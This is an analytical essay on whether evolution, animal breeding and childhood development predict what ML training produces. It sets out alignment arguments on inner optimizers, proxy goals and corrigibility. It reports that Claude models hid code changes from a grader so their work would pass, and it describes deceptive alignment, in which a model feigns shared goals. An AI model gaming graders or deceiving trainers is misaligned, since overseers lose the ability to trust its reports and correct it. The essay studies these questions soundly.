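# How well biological analogies predict the results of machine learning training

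## What is being compared, and what counts as a test

Biological analogies in machine learning are arguments that reason from evolution, animal breeding or child development to what a trained AI system will be like. They are common in writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. One such argument is that evolution did not give humans the goal of spreading their genes, so training may not give an AI system the goal its developers had in mind. Others reason from the breeding of wolves into dogs, or from how early experience shapes a child. Each analogy implies a claim about the results of training. Researchers can test such claims by training the same network many times and changing one condition, which they cannot do with human evolution.

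### How training changes a network

An artificial neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its smallest working part is the artificial neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with one more adjustable number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a set of lecture notes by the physicist Masanori Hanada, gives the example of a neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. With both weights at 1 and the bias at −1.5, the neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the bias is changed to −0.5, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Changing one number changes the neuron's behaviour without anyone rewriting a rule. Current models have a great many such numbers. The open model that *Kimi K3* (2026) describes has 2.8 trillion.

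Training needs a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. This measure is the loss, and lower is better. Gradient descent is training that repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For each weight the rule is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The slope is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the step size.

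Suppose a network has a single weight, and its output is the input times that weight. The training example has an input of 2 and a correct output of 6, so the ideal weight is 3. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. If the loss is half the square of the error, the loss is 8 and its slope with respect to the weight is −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and reduces the loss to 2.88. A second step moves the weight to 2.28 and reduces the loss to about 1.04. The steps shrink as the error shrinks, so the weight approaches 3 more and more slowly.

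The steps have to be small because the slope shows how the loss changes only near the current weight. At a learning rate of 0.6, the first step would overshoot to 5.8, and the loss would rise to 15.68.

In a real network, the computer calculates a slope for every weight and adjusts all the weights at once, usually using a small random batch of examples at each step. Training stops making progress when no small step lowers the loss, even if a better set of weights exists. It can also lower the loss using any pattern that fits the examples, whether or not it is the intended one. Hanada imagines a network that learns to tell dogs from cats on a set of photographs in which several Siberian huskies stand in snow. The network may learn that snow means dog. It could then do well on its training pictures but fail on a cat in the snow. Much of the alignment argument from evolution concerns the same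 kind of failure, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one.

### The stages of training a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it learns to predict text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the sum, over all positions, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69 and a probability of 0.9 contributes −0.11, so training the model to maximize the sum raises the probability it gives to the correct token. Developers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of fully open models, on 15.1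 trillion tokens.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a pretrained model as having a great deal of knowledge but being able to do almost nothing with it on command. Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a narrower set of examples or tasks, partly addresses this problem. Developers typically collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to give those responses a high probability.

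In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, a grader scores the result, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The action may be an answer to a mathematics problem or an hour of work on a computer program. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used programs to avoid the noise of a learned judge, which was possible because every task had an answer that a program could check. No such program exists for open-ended writing, so *Rufus-Air* (2026) used a reward model, a network that outputs a score for each response. ItKept agentic tasks and complicated instructions out of that stage because the reward model could not judge them reliably.

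A grader does not always measure what its builders wanted it to measure. The AI company Anthropic (2026) reported that in some training exercises its Claude models hid code changes from the automated grader so that their work would pass.

According to *What Broke & Why*, RL reshapes attempts that the model already makes and cannot reinforce one that it never makes. Breeders are similarly limited, since they can only pick from the animals they have. Pretraining seems different, because the text supplies the right answer at every position and the weights move towards it even if the model would hardly ever have produced it. A comparison with selection could therefore suit one stage of training and not another.

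The three-stage picture is a simplification. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that the training of frontier models now includes a "midtraining" stage on selected data, between pretraining and the later stages. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was midtrained on about 1.9 trillion tokens. Its developers then used RL to train five separate copies for five kinds of work, merged the copies' weights into one model in a few minutes, and only then fine-tuned it on demonstrations. The merger has no obvious counterpart in an animal's life.

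### Selection, fitness and what an animal inherits

The basic process on the biological side is natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives three conditions for it from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the relevant respect. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, so they starve less often and leave more young, which inherit the long legs. After enough generations, long legs are common. Selective breeding works the same way, except that people choose which animals or plants reproduce.

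Evolutionary biologists often describe the outcome in terms of inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Relatives carry many of the same genes, so they count in proportion to their relatedness, which is one-half for a full sibling and one-eighth for a cousin. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain in offspring, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Suppose an act leaves an animal with one fewer offspring and gives a relative three more. Selection favours the act if the relative is a full sibling (3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which is more than 1) but not if it is a cousin (3 × 1/8 = 0.375).

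Inclusive fitness is counted more strictly than the short definition suggests. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, stress that each offspring must count only once, to the credit of the individual whose action produced it. They were answering biologists who want to replace inclusive fitness with another concept. Neither side's way of counting requires an animal to know anything about its fitness. Wild and West write that selection leads organisms to appear "as if" they were designed to maximize inclusive fitness. A wolf that chases a deer may want only the deer, not descendants.

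Selection changes behaviour only through the genome, which is small compared with the brain's wiring. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) estimated that the human genome can hold about one gigabyte, while the brain has some 100 trillion connections. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculated that a full wiring list for the human cortex alone would take 100,000 to a million times more information than the genome holds. The genome of a worm with 302 neurons has ample room for such a list, but a mammal's genome can carry only rules for growing a brain, and experience has to fill in much of the rest.

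Those rules can still specify a lot. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and Zador cites experiments in which young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species dug burrows like those of their biological parents. Other abilities depend on both inheritance and experience. Rat pups form an internal map the first time they explore open ground, so the ability to make maps is innate, but the map's contents depend on where the rat has been.

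Neuroscientists use "learning" to mean a lasting change in behaviour that comes from an individual's experience, while machine learning researchers use it for everything that ends up in the weights. Zador describes animals as the product of two nested processes, lifetime learning within evolution, and argues that training a network has to do the work of both. "Supervised evolution" would therefore be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning". A writer can liken pretraining to the evolution of a species or to the childhood of one animal, but these comparisons have different implications and neither is exact. Developers fine-tuning a model start from all the weights that pretraining produced, whereas a newborn animal gets from its parents' brains only what passes through the genome or through teaching.

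### The scoring rule

With this much freedom in the choice of comparison, it is easy to find one that suits any result. The philosopher Karl Popper made that complaint about psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history. Their defenders, Popper said, could adjust them after the event to explain anything, so nothing could ever count against them. A biological comparison therefore earns a score only through a prediction that meets three conditions:

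- It says what training will produce, in terms that a researcher could look for in a trained system.
- It comes from the biology. If anyone who understood gradient descent would have predicted the same thing without ever hearing of wolves, success says little for the wolves.
- It can fail. At least one result that the test might have returned would count against it.

A test of biological analogies must also distinguish forecasts made before a result from explanations fitted to it afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reviews the long debate over why this distinction should matter. The philosopher Patrick Maher offers one reason in a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first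 99 right. The two lists are identical, but only the second person gives anyone a reason to bet on the hundredth flip. Maher takes success in advance as evidence that the forecaster has a reliable method, and it is uncertain whether biological analogies provide one.

A second reason for caution is that someone who learns an experimental result first and then searches animals, plants and microbes for a parallel will probably find one. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some were likely to match by chance. Biology offers far more material for such matches than that study had.

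Some philosophers think the distinction between predicting a result and fitting a hypothesis to it afterwards is overrated. John Maynard Keynes held that when a hypothesis is proposed adds nothing to its support, and Colin Howson pointed out that fitted hypotheses can be very well supported. For example, the share of black tickets in a large sample drawn from an urn gives a good estimate of the share in the whole urn. Howson is right about this case, but it relies on a well-understood model connecting the sample to the urn's contents, and nobody has a comparable model connecting animals such as wolves to neural networks. Keynes's objection is better, and the sensible response is to care less about when a forecast was made and more about what the forecaster knew. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* counts a claim about a past event as a prediction if the person making it does not know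 how the event turned out. A claim about an old experiment can therefore count as a forecast, provided that nobody used the result to arrive at it. An explanation fitted to a known result, however neat, is not judged until it yields a new prediction.

Predictions that qualify receive one of four verdicts: held, held but for a different reason, failed, or untested. For example, suppose a writer reasons from birds that lost the ability to fly on islands without predators. Flight muscle uses energy, so with nothing to flee from, the birds that grew less of it left more offspring. The writer predicts that a language model that reads both French and English will lose its ability to read French if developers fine-tune it for a long time on English alone, because an unused ability is a disadvantage.

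The prediction is untested until someone runs the experiment. It fails if the model's scores on a French test stay where they were. If the scores collapse, the writer predicted the outcome correctly, but the French may not have faded for the predicted reason, that training penalized the weights it relied on. Researchers can check this by training the model with and without a penalty for large weights in the loss. If French fades only with the penalty, the prediction held for the reason given, and developers could save the French by dropping the penalty. If it fades just as fast without the penalty, the penalty had little to do with it, and the prediction held for a different reason. It is more likely that the English examples changed weights on which the French also depended, in which case developers would need to mix some French into the training. If the scores collapse and nobody has checked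 why, the prediction counts as having held, with its cause unknown.

Suppose the model keeps its French, and the writer answers that ostriches kept their wings and use them for display. That is true, but the comparison now fits both outcomes, and the original prediction still failed.

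## The arguments from evolution and breeding, and what each predicts

The alignment argument from evolution appears mostly in three works, which rely on biology to different degrees. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues treat evolution lightly in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A footnote describes it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that the problem can exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives evolution far more weight in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), as the only known case of an optimization process producing general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a version of the argument for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where it takes up the fourth chapter, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, and several online supplements.

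Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection and gradient descent both build a system through many small changes that improve a score, and nobody designs the result.
2. For natural selection, the score was inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Selection produced human brains, which search for ways to reach goals of their own.
4. Those goals are not fitness. They are things that went along with fitness in the ancestral environment, such as sweet food, sex and friendship.
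5. Once people had more options, their goals and their fitness came apart, and people followed their goals. Contraception is the standard example.
6. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that led to this outcome.
7. So a sufficiently capable AI system will pursue goals that differ from its training target, and the difference will show once the system has new options.

Premises 2 to 5 are about biology, and biologists can dispute them. Premise 6 connects them to AI, and alignment researchers disagree mainly about that step.

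### Three separate predictions

The conclusion combines three predictions, any of which could be wrong even if the others were right. One is that training will produce inner optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues, who call them mesa-optimizers, define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Whether a network is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally, which we cannot determine from its behaviour alone.

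Their main reason to expect inner optimizers is that search pays off when a system meets many different situations. They illustrate this with a simple model. Training can do a limited amount of optimization, P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The system will meet N kinds of situation, and each needs its own response. Training can spend its bits on tuning ready-made responses, but it has to spread them over all N situations. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) bits on building a searcher, which then contributes x bits of its own in whatever situation it meets. The total for each situation is:

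(P − f(x)) / N + x

A greater variety of situations favours search. Suppose P is 1,000, each bit of search takes 10 bits to build, and the system has enough computing time for at most 50 bits of search. With 5 situations, ready-made responses alone provide 200 bits per situation, while a system with the full 50 bits of search gets 150. With 100 situations, ready-made responses alone provide 10 bits per situation, and the system with search gets 55.

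The biological counterpart is that plants have fixed responses, while animals with brains can work out what to do as situations arise. The model doesn't depend on this comparison, so the prediction relies less on biology than it seems to. One biological detail even counts against the prediction. A brain's design has to fit in a small genome, which may have favoured compact, general methods such as search. Gradient descent has no such limit because it sets every weight directly, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. They also warn that nobody has a precise general definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

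The argument also predicts that these systems will pursue proxy goals, which match the training target during training but can differ from it elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to find the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. If the developers then paint the doors blue and scatter some red objects around, the first agent goes to the door, while the second still navigates well but goes to the red objects. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation while pursuing a goal that its trainers did not intend.

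In the online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain why selection should produce desires for proxies before it produces a desire for the outcome being selected for. A squirrel that stored nuts because it wanted descendants would need to understand winter, food, mating and the links between them. But its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them had such a brain, and a slight urge to hide nuts was enough to help. Similarly, genes could tie the sensation of sugar to an existing reward system much more easily than they could build in a concept of nutrition. The human taste for sugar is therefore a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to behave in the same way, reinforcing whatever mechanism most easily improves the score at the time, and they expect later, more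 capable versions of the system to inherit these mechanisms.

The word "unpredictable" in their title makes the theory hard to test, because if any odd preference counts as a proxy, almost any misbehaviour will confirm the theory. *AGI Ruin* has a more precise version. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it has no errors to correct when a wrong goal earns full marks on the training examples. When circumstances change, the system should therefore remain competent but stop serving the intended goal. This prediction would be wrong if the system kept both its competence and the intended goal, or lost both.

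Finally, the argument predicts that the system's motives will not include the training criterion, just as few people care how common their genes are. *AGI Ruin* cautiously claims that training hard on an exact loss function does not thereby create a system that keeps pursuing that function in new environments. If this means only that training doesn't guarantee a motive to pursue the function, it is nearly impossible to refute. The stronger claim, that training will not normally produce that motive, is testable. The opposite result would be reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

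*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* conflates the last two predictions. It compares chatbots' flattery to a squirrel's urge to hide nuts, but then describes AI systems as learning to do whatever makes people press thumbs-up, which is the training signal. A squirrel with the equivalent motive would try to have as many descendants as possible, and the analogy assumes that squirrels don't do this. The two motives lead to different behaviour. A model with an urge to flatter would keep flattering a grader it knew disliked flattery, while a model that wanted approval would stop.

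A system might also work out what its grader rewards and supply it only as a means to another goal, behaving as though it shared the training objective without having adopted it. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Researchers who catch a model reasoning about its grader therefore know that it is considering the grader's criterion, but they still have to find out whether it pursues reward for its own sake.

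### Two ways to line up evolution with AI

Critics of the evolution argument mostly accept that humans do not pursue fitness, but they object to how it maps biology onto machine learning. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes uses the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. Byrnes compares the human genome to the code that researchers write to train the program, a lifetime of learning to the training itself, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained player. Engineers take over evolution's role in this comparison.

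| In biology | If evolution matches training | If evolution matches design |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Researchers choosing the code, the network's layout and the reward |
| The genome | The weights | The training code |
| An inborn reward, such as pleasure in sweetness | A goal inside the trained model | The reward function |
| A lifetime of learning | What the finished model works out while it runs | Gradient descent |
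| An adult who grew up in the modern world | The trained model in conditions unlike its training | A new model, trained on different data |

The last row, on contraception and junk food, matters most for the argument. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that no human was trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. People alive today learned their values from modern experiences. Someone likes ice cream because they ate some and their brain rewarded them for it. On this view, ancestral and modern humans are two training runs of the same learning system on different data, so the difference between them shows little about what one trained model will do when its surroundings change.

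Pope also argues that evolution and AI training differ in scale. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Death then erases nearly everything it learned, except what culture passes on, and natural selection takes one small step. No developer trains AI systems this way. Natural selection shaped values only indirectly, by acting on the process that forms them, whereas gradient descent changes the model's own thinking at every step.

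This suggests a different explanation for why humans do not want fitness. Selection can act only on traits that vary. No ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could want it, and selection could not favour wanting it. Hubinger and colleagues noticed the same difficulty. Early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed, so evolution would have had to build in a model of it from scratch. Goals involving food and pain were much easier to build in. A language model, by contrast, can learn what "honest" or "helpful" means during pretraining, before anyone rewards it for being either.

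This objection greatly weakens premise 6. If humans lack the goal because their ancestors lacked the concept, the human case gives no reason to expect that a system with the concept will also fail to adopt the goal. But having the concept does not guarantee that the system will adopt the goal. A model can have an accurate concept of kindness and use it to predict what kind people write without adopting kindness as a goal.

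Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the genome is a narrow channel but draw the opposite conclusion from it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that the genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying. Genes that made people into real friends were a compact way to make them look like good friends, and some humans ended up caring about honesty for its own sake. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so that shortcut is less necessary, and a model can learn to sound friendly without being friendly. Both sides agree that the narrow channel matters, but they disagree about whether losing it makes good values easier or harder to instil. Comparing models with humans cannot settle this, since humans have only ever had the narrow channel.

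*AGI Ruin* anticipated objections of this kind and dismissed them, replying that critics gave weight to other data while ignoring the only case in which an outer optimization process produced general intelligence. But the number of cases depends on which biological process is compared to training. If it is a lifetime of learning, there are billions of cases, one for each person who has grown up, and researchers can still observe them.

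The choice between the mappings depends partly on an old dispute in psychology about how much people learn within a lifetime. CuriousApe11 (2023) asked about the comparison in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, on the forum LessWrong. Byrnes answered that evolution had mostly designed a learning algorithm, which then runs within a lifetime. Byrnes contrasted this view with that of Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, whose school gives lifetime learning a smaller role, and placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school. Comparing evolution with training makes sense if most human values are inborn, but childhood is the better match if people learn most of them.

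Byrnes expects very difficult problems with learned goals even if evolution is matched with design. Humans also fail to pursue what their own reward system rewards. For example, most people would refuse to press a button that would give them endless pleasure but kill someone they love. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* recounts a version of the evolution story from Byrnes that survives Pope's criticism. In it, an intelligent designer called Ev gives the first humans an aversion to injury, a liking for sugar and an urge to explore, all for sensible reasons, and then leaves for 100,000 years. Ev returns to find humans exploring video games from the sofa and taking drugs to suppress the appetite that Ev designed. The trouble comes from the long absence, so the story predicts that an AI system's goals will drift furthest from its developers' intentions when it goes on learning for a long time with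 nobody correcting it.

The two analogies lead to different predictions about the same model. Suppose developers train an assistant by rewarding it for repairing faulty programs. If training works like evolution, the assistant may end up wanting some odd correlate of repaired programs that nobody could have named in advance and that will appear only when it has new options. If training works like childhood, the assistant's values should have a lot in common with whatever it was doing and thinking about when it was rewarded, just as someone who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to abolish dogs if given great power. Developers who read the assistant's rewarded attempts could then foresee much of what it will value, including a taste for cheating if cheating earned the reward.

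Pope's explanation also implies a test that the original argument does not. Developers could teach only one of two models the concept behind the intended goal, then give both the same reinforcement learning. If humans failed to want fitness because they lacked the concept, the model that was taught the concept should adopt the goal more often. If outer training does not shape inner goals, teaching the concept should make little difference.

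The two mappings make nearly the same prediction about reward-seeking, however. People do not generally pursue fitness or the activation of their reward circuits, although some drug use comes close to the latter. A model that cared about its score above everything else would therefore fit poorly with both mappings.

### The comparison with breeding

Developers can notice that their methods are going wrong and change them, whereas natural selection had no intentions and could not. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this the most important difference and proposes animal breeding as a better analogy. Christiano imagines a programme that breeds humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction or shutdown). It would probably produce people who were friendly and corrigible across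 the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme with care, it might plausibly break down only at abilities far beyond those of anyone alive.

Christiano has also compared training for corrigibility with breeding for docility, which should be much easier than breeding an animal to care about something precise and complicated. Breeders and developers can design situations that reveal which goal an animal or model has learned, whereas no environment in evolution was designed to separate the desire for sugar from the desire for descendants. Developers can, for example, include mazes with blue doors in training, or cases in which the model appears to be unobserved.

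The breeding argument conflicts directly with *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility runs counter to goal-directed reasoning, because a system that has been switched off cannot achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. Training such a system to accept being switched off would be like teaching one that has learned arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The lesson might hold on the sums it practised, but it would probably fail on new ones. The breeding argument predicts that trained docility will extend well past the training examples, while *AGI Ruin* predicts that it will fail as the system becomes more capable and meets unfamiliar problems.

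Dogs are the usual example in the argument from breeding. People shaped the conditions in which dogs lived and chose which of them had puppies, much as developers choose a model's training text and decide what to reward. Breeding should be judged by whether dogs behave as their breeders wanted, not by whether they maximize their descendants in every environment. Dogs mostly do behave as their breeders wanted, and the breeds that attack people unprovoked are largely those that people bred for aggression.

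Gradient descent also has some advantages over breeding. It does not have to wait for a useful variation to appear, and a language model can learn a complicated idea such as "what people want from a companion" from text, while a breeder has no practical way to write that idea into a dog's genome. In these respects training looks more like human learning than like breeding. But breeding is the better analogy for control over the reward, because developers can decline to reward cruelty, while parents cannot reprogramme a child's brain to stop enjoying it.

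Good behaviour in dogs does not show that they would be safe with much greater powers. A superintelligent dog might be devoted to the idea of an owner and conclude that it could create better owners than humans, a tendency few people have ever needed to breed against.

Defenders of the evolution argument have two replies to the breeding comparison. The first is that selection controls only the traits that someone checks. A tiger is bright orange to human eyes, but it hides well from deer, which cannot easily tell orange from green. Hiding from deer required a certain pattern and brightness, but the hue could be almost anything. Breeders who selected dogs for flat faces also got breathing problems, as in pugs and bulldogs. Geneticists call a change in one trait caused by selection on another a correlated response. Dog breeders at least started with a familiar animal, whereas developers start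 with a network they understand poorly and may not know which traits they have failed to check.

This reply is right about pugs, but it can easily be taken too far. If unchecked traits could take any form, no network would ever do well on examples outside its training set, and networks routinely do. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the character Simplicia similarly objects that experience flatly contradicts the idea that training for something cannot produce it. Networks probably do well on new examples because they tend towards simple patterns that fit their training data, which rules out most of the strange alternatives. The remaining worry is that the simplest pattern that fits might not be the intended one. *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to expect this when people do the grading. Human graders make regular, describable mistakes, so a model that fits their scores perfectly has learned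 the mistakes too.

The other reply is that dogs, once bred, have stayed in a world that humans run. Humans themselves went from small bands with few ways to change their surroundings to a civilization that can make almost anything, and with each new power they found more ways to satisfy their desires without having children. An AI system that moved from answering questions to running factories and laboratories would go through a similar change, which its developers could not properly rehearse. Giving someone command of a single battalion does not show how they would act as emperor of the world, and no sensible person would believe a test that told them they had become emperor.

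Christiano answers that no such leap needs to happen. Developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually grow, so that each version faces conditions only a little different from the last. That would help with changes in ability, but less with changes in opportunity, which can be sudden. A model with the same weights may answer questions one day and have control of a company's computers the next.

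### What would count against each prediction

These arguments lead to different predictions, some of which conflict. In the table, the "evolution" argument is the original one, which compares training to evolution, and the "childhood" argument compares training to a lifetime of learning.

| Argument | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training on varied tasks produces inner optimizers | Researchers trace how a highly capable model makes its decisions and find no internal search |
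| Evolution | When the training target and a proxy come apart, the model stays competent and follows the proxy | The model follows the intended target, or loses its competence along with its goal |
| Evolution | The training criterion is absent from the model's motives | The model tracks what it believes the grader rewards, and does so for the reward itself |
| Childhood | A model's values resemble what earned it reward, so developers can largely foresee them | Its goals have no traceable connection with its rewarded behaviour |
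| Childhood | A model that already has the concept of the intended goal adopts that goal more readily | Teaching the concept first makes no difference |
| Childhood, with an absent designer | Goals drift further the longer a system learns without correction | Long uncorrected learning leaves its goals where they were |
| Breeding | Training for docility produces docility well beyond the training examples | Docility fails after a small gain in ability or a slight change of setting |
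| Reply to breeding | Training on one trait changes others that nobody scored | Unscored traits stay where they were |
| Reply to breeding | A model that behaved well in training behaves differently once it has many more options | Its behaviour holds as developers widen its options |

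## Whether the biology supports the lessons drawn from it

Most of these predictions rest on a factual claim about humans or other animals. If the claim is false, the prediction may still come true, but its success would not show that the biological analogy works. Three of the claims are open to serious doubt: that human behaviour no longer serves the reproductive fitness evolution selected for, that evolution's failure to make people want fitness shows how hard it is to instil a goal, and that breeding foxes for tameness also changed their ears and coats.

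### Humans and fitness

Sotala argues in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* that fitness was never the target of natural selection, only a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait.

Sotala imagines someone breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene, 16 carry two copies of a "dark" one, and 48 carry one of each. Choosing by appearance, the breeder lets all the light moths, three-quarters of the mixed ones and half of the dark ones breed. If each parent passes on 100 copies, the 120 light copies in the original population become 5,400, and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The genes' fitnesses are therefore 45 for light and 32.5 for dark, the number of new copies per original copy. But it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness rather than at light moths.

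Natural selection can also reverse which trait it favours. Peppered moths in England were mostly light until soot blackened some industrial cities and made dark moths harder for birds to see. Dark moths became the majority there, and light ones returned when the pollution fell. Sotala concludes that evolution selects for a shifting collection of traits, so there was no single target for humans to abandon. If so, a developer who always rewards the same thing should get it more reliably than evolution did.

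The commenter leogao replied under Sotala's post that these traits are not chosen at random. Moths darkened because dark moths survived better, and later lightened for the same reason. One rule about survival and reproduction explains both changes, while "selection for darkness" explains only one. This seems right, and it makes fitness a reasonable shorthand for what natural selection favors. Similarly, when a program learns Go by playing against other versions of itself, a tactic works until its opponents learn to counter it, but winning earns the reward throughout. Sotala's idea of a steady target also describes a language model's training poorly, because the target changes from one stage to the next.

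Sotala's argument about what humans want is stronger. *AGI Ruin* presents contraception as part of a recent burst of technology that broke the link between human desires and fitness. But a desire for sex was never enough to leave descendants, because a newborn that nobody looks after dies. Selection must also have favoured wanting children and wanting to care for them, and people have always weighed those desires against others. Foragers, who have to carry their young children from place to place, often limit their families by infanticide. Anthropologists recorded that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Farmers, who can put children to work, have larger families. Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which 78% of the people polled either had children or wanted them.

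Wanting children is much closer to fitness than wanting sugar is, so the usual examples exaggerate how far human motives have diverged from fitness. The evolution argument can still hold, because it requires only that old drives have new consequences, not that humans have acquired new drives. leogao gives falling birth rates as an example. Old drives can also produce unprecedented behaviour. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, but until very recently nobody could act on them by eradicating smallpox.

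In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell accepts that evolution had a target and argues that humans hit it. Cannell estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species, measured by copies of their genes. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually made species lose interest in reproducing, there should be ruins left by earlier intelligent species that did so.

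Commenters objected that selection doesn't maximise population size. Suppose that carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of their species, but that each copy of A makes every member reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. A will spread and B will disappear, even if A eventually drives the species extinct. Similarly, a bush that evolves a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trees replace bushes. Once there are only trees, they shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and between species. It does, but far more of it happens within a species, where only doing better than the others matters, so population growth is the wrong measure of what selection favours.

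Average birth rates are not a very good measure either. One participant in the same discussion put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population steady, with many developed countries below that level. But any population that stayed about the same size for thousands of years must also have averaged about two surviving children per woman. Better evidence is that parents in rich countries could raise many more children than a forager could, but mostly choose not to. Selection may eventually correct this, since people who want large families leave more descendants, but that would take many generations, and birth rates have fallen within a few.

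The human case supports the modest lesson that a drive selection favoured for its results can persist after those results change, and Sotala accepts this much. It does not support the stronger lesson that a capable system's behaviour will end up unrecognizably far from its training target, because most people still want children and go to great trouble to keep them alive. An AI system that kept as much of its intended goal as humans have kept of theirs might still do harm, but its developers would recognize the goal.

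### What fits in a genome

Even if humans had strayed much further, the reason might not apply to AI. Zador estimates that the human genome holds one gigabyte and the brain has 100 trillion connections, which works out to one bit for every 12,500 connections.

This limits the goals that evolution could install. Genes can tie a reward to the taste of sugar because the taste arrives along nerves that grow in much the same way in everybody. But people who have the idea of spreading their genes acquire it years after birth, and store it in connections that are shaped by experience and differ from one brain to the next. Because genes are fixed at conception, they have no practical way to attach a desire to those connections. AI developers would face a similar limit if they had to give a model an abstract goal by choosing only the layout of its network and the settings of its training program,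 without ever looking at what it learned.

Experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, are evidence that a small genome can specify more than crude behaviour. They gave every neuron in an artificial network a label made of binary digits. For each layer, a much smaller network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. The small networks represented the genome, and the large network they generated represented the brain.

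The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task and then trained the small ones to reproduce its weights. They rebuilt the large network from the small ones, trained it a little more, and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the simplest experiment. They then tested the rebuilt network without further training, which is analogous to testing an animal at birth.

The task in that experiment was to recognize handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small ones had 1,973 between them, a 322-fold compression. Guessing would score 10% on either task in the table.

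| Task | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score after full training without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights in the digit network, its score fell to chance, so the code had captured how the connections were arranged and not just their typical sizes. The method also worked for reinforcement learning, where a network compressed about 3,500-fold still played the video game BeamRider very well from the start.

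Compression sometimes kept the more general parts of what a network had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues used the first layer of the photograph network to start a new network, which then learned to read house numbers. The new network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data with the compressed version of the layer, compared with 4.8 passes with a direct copy. But a network that began with the compressed digit weights learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one that began with random weights.

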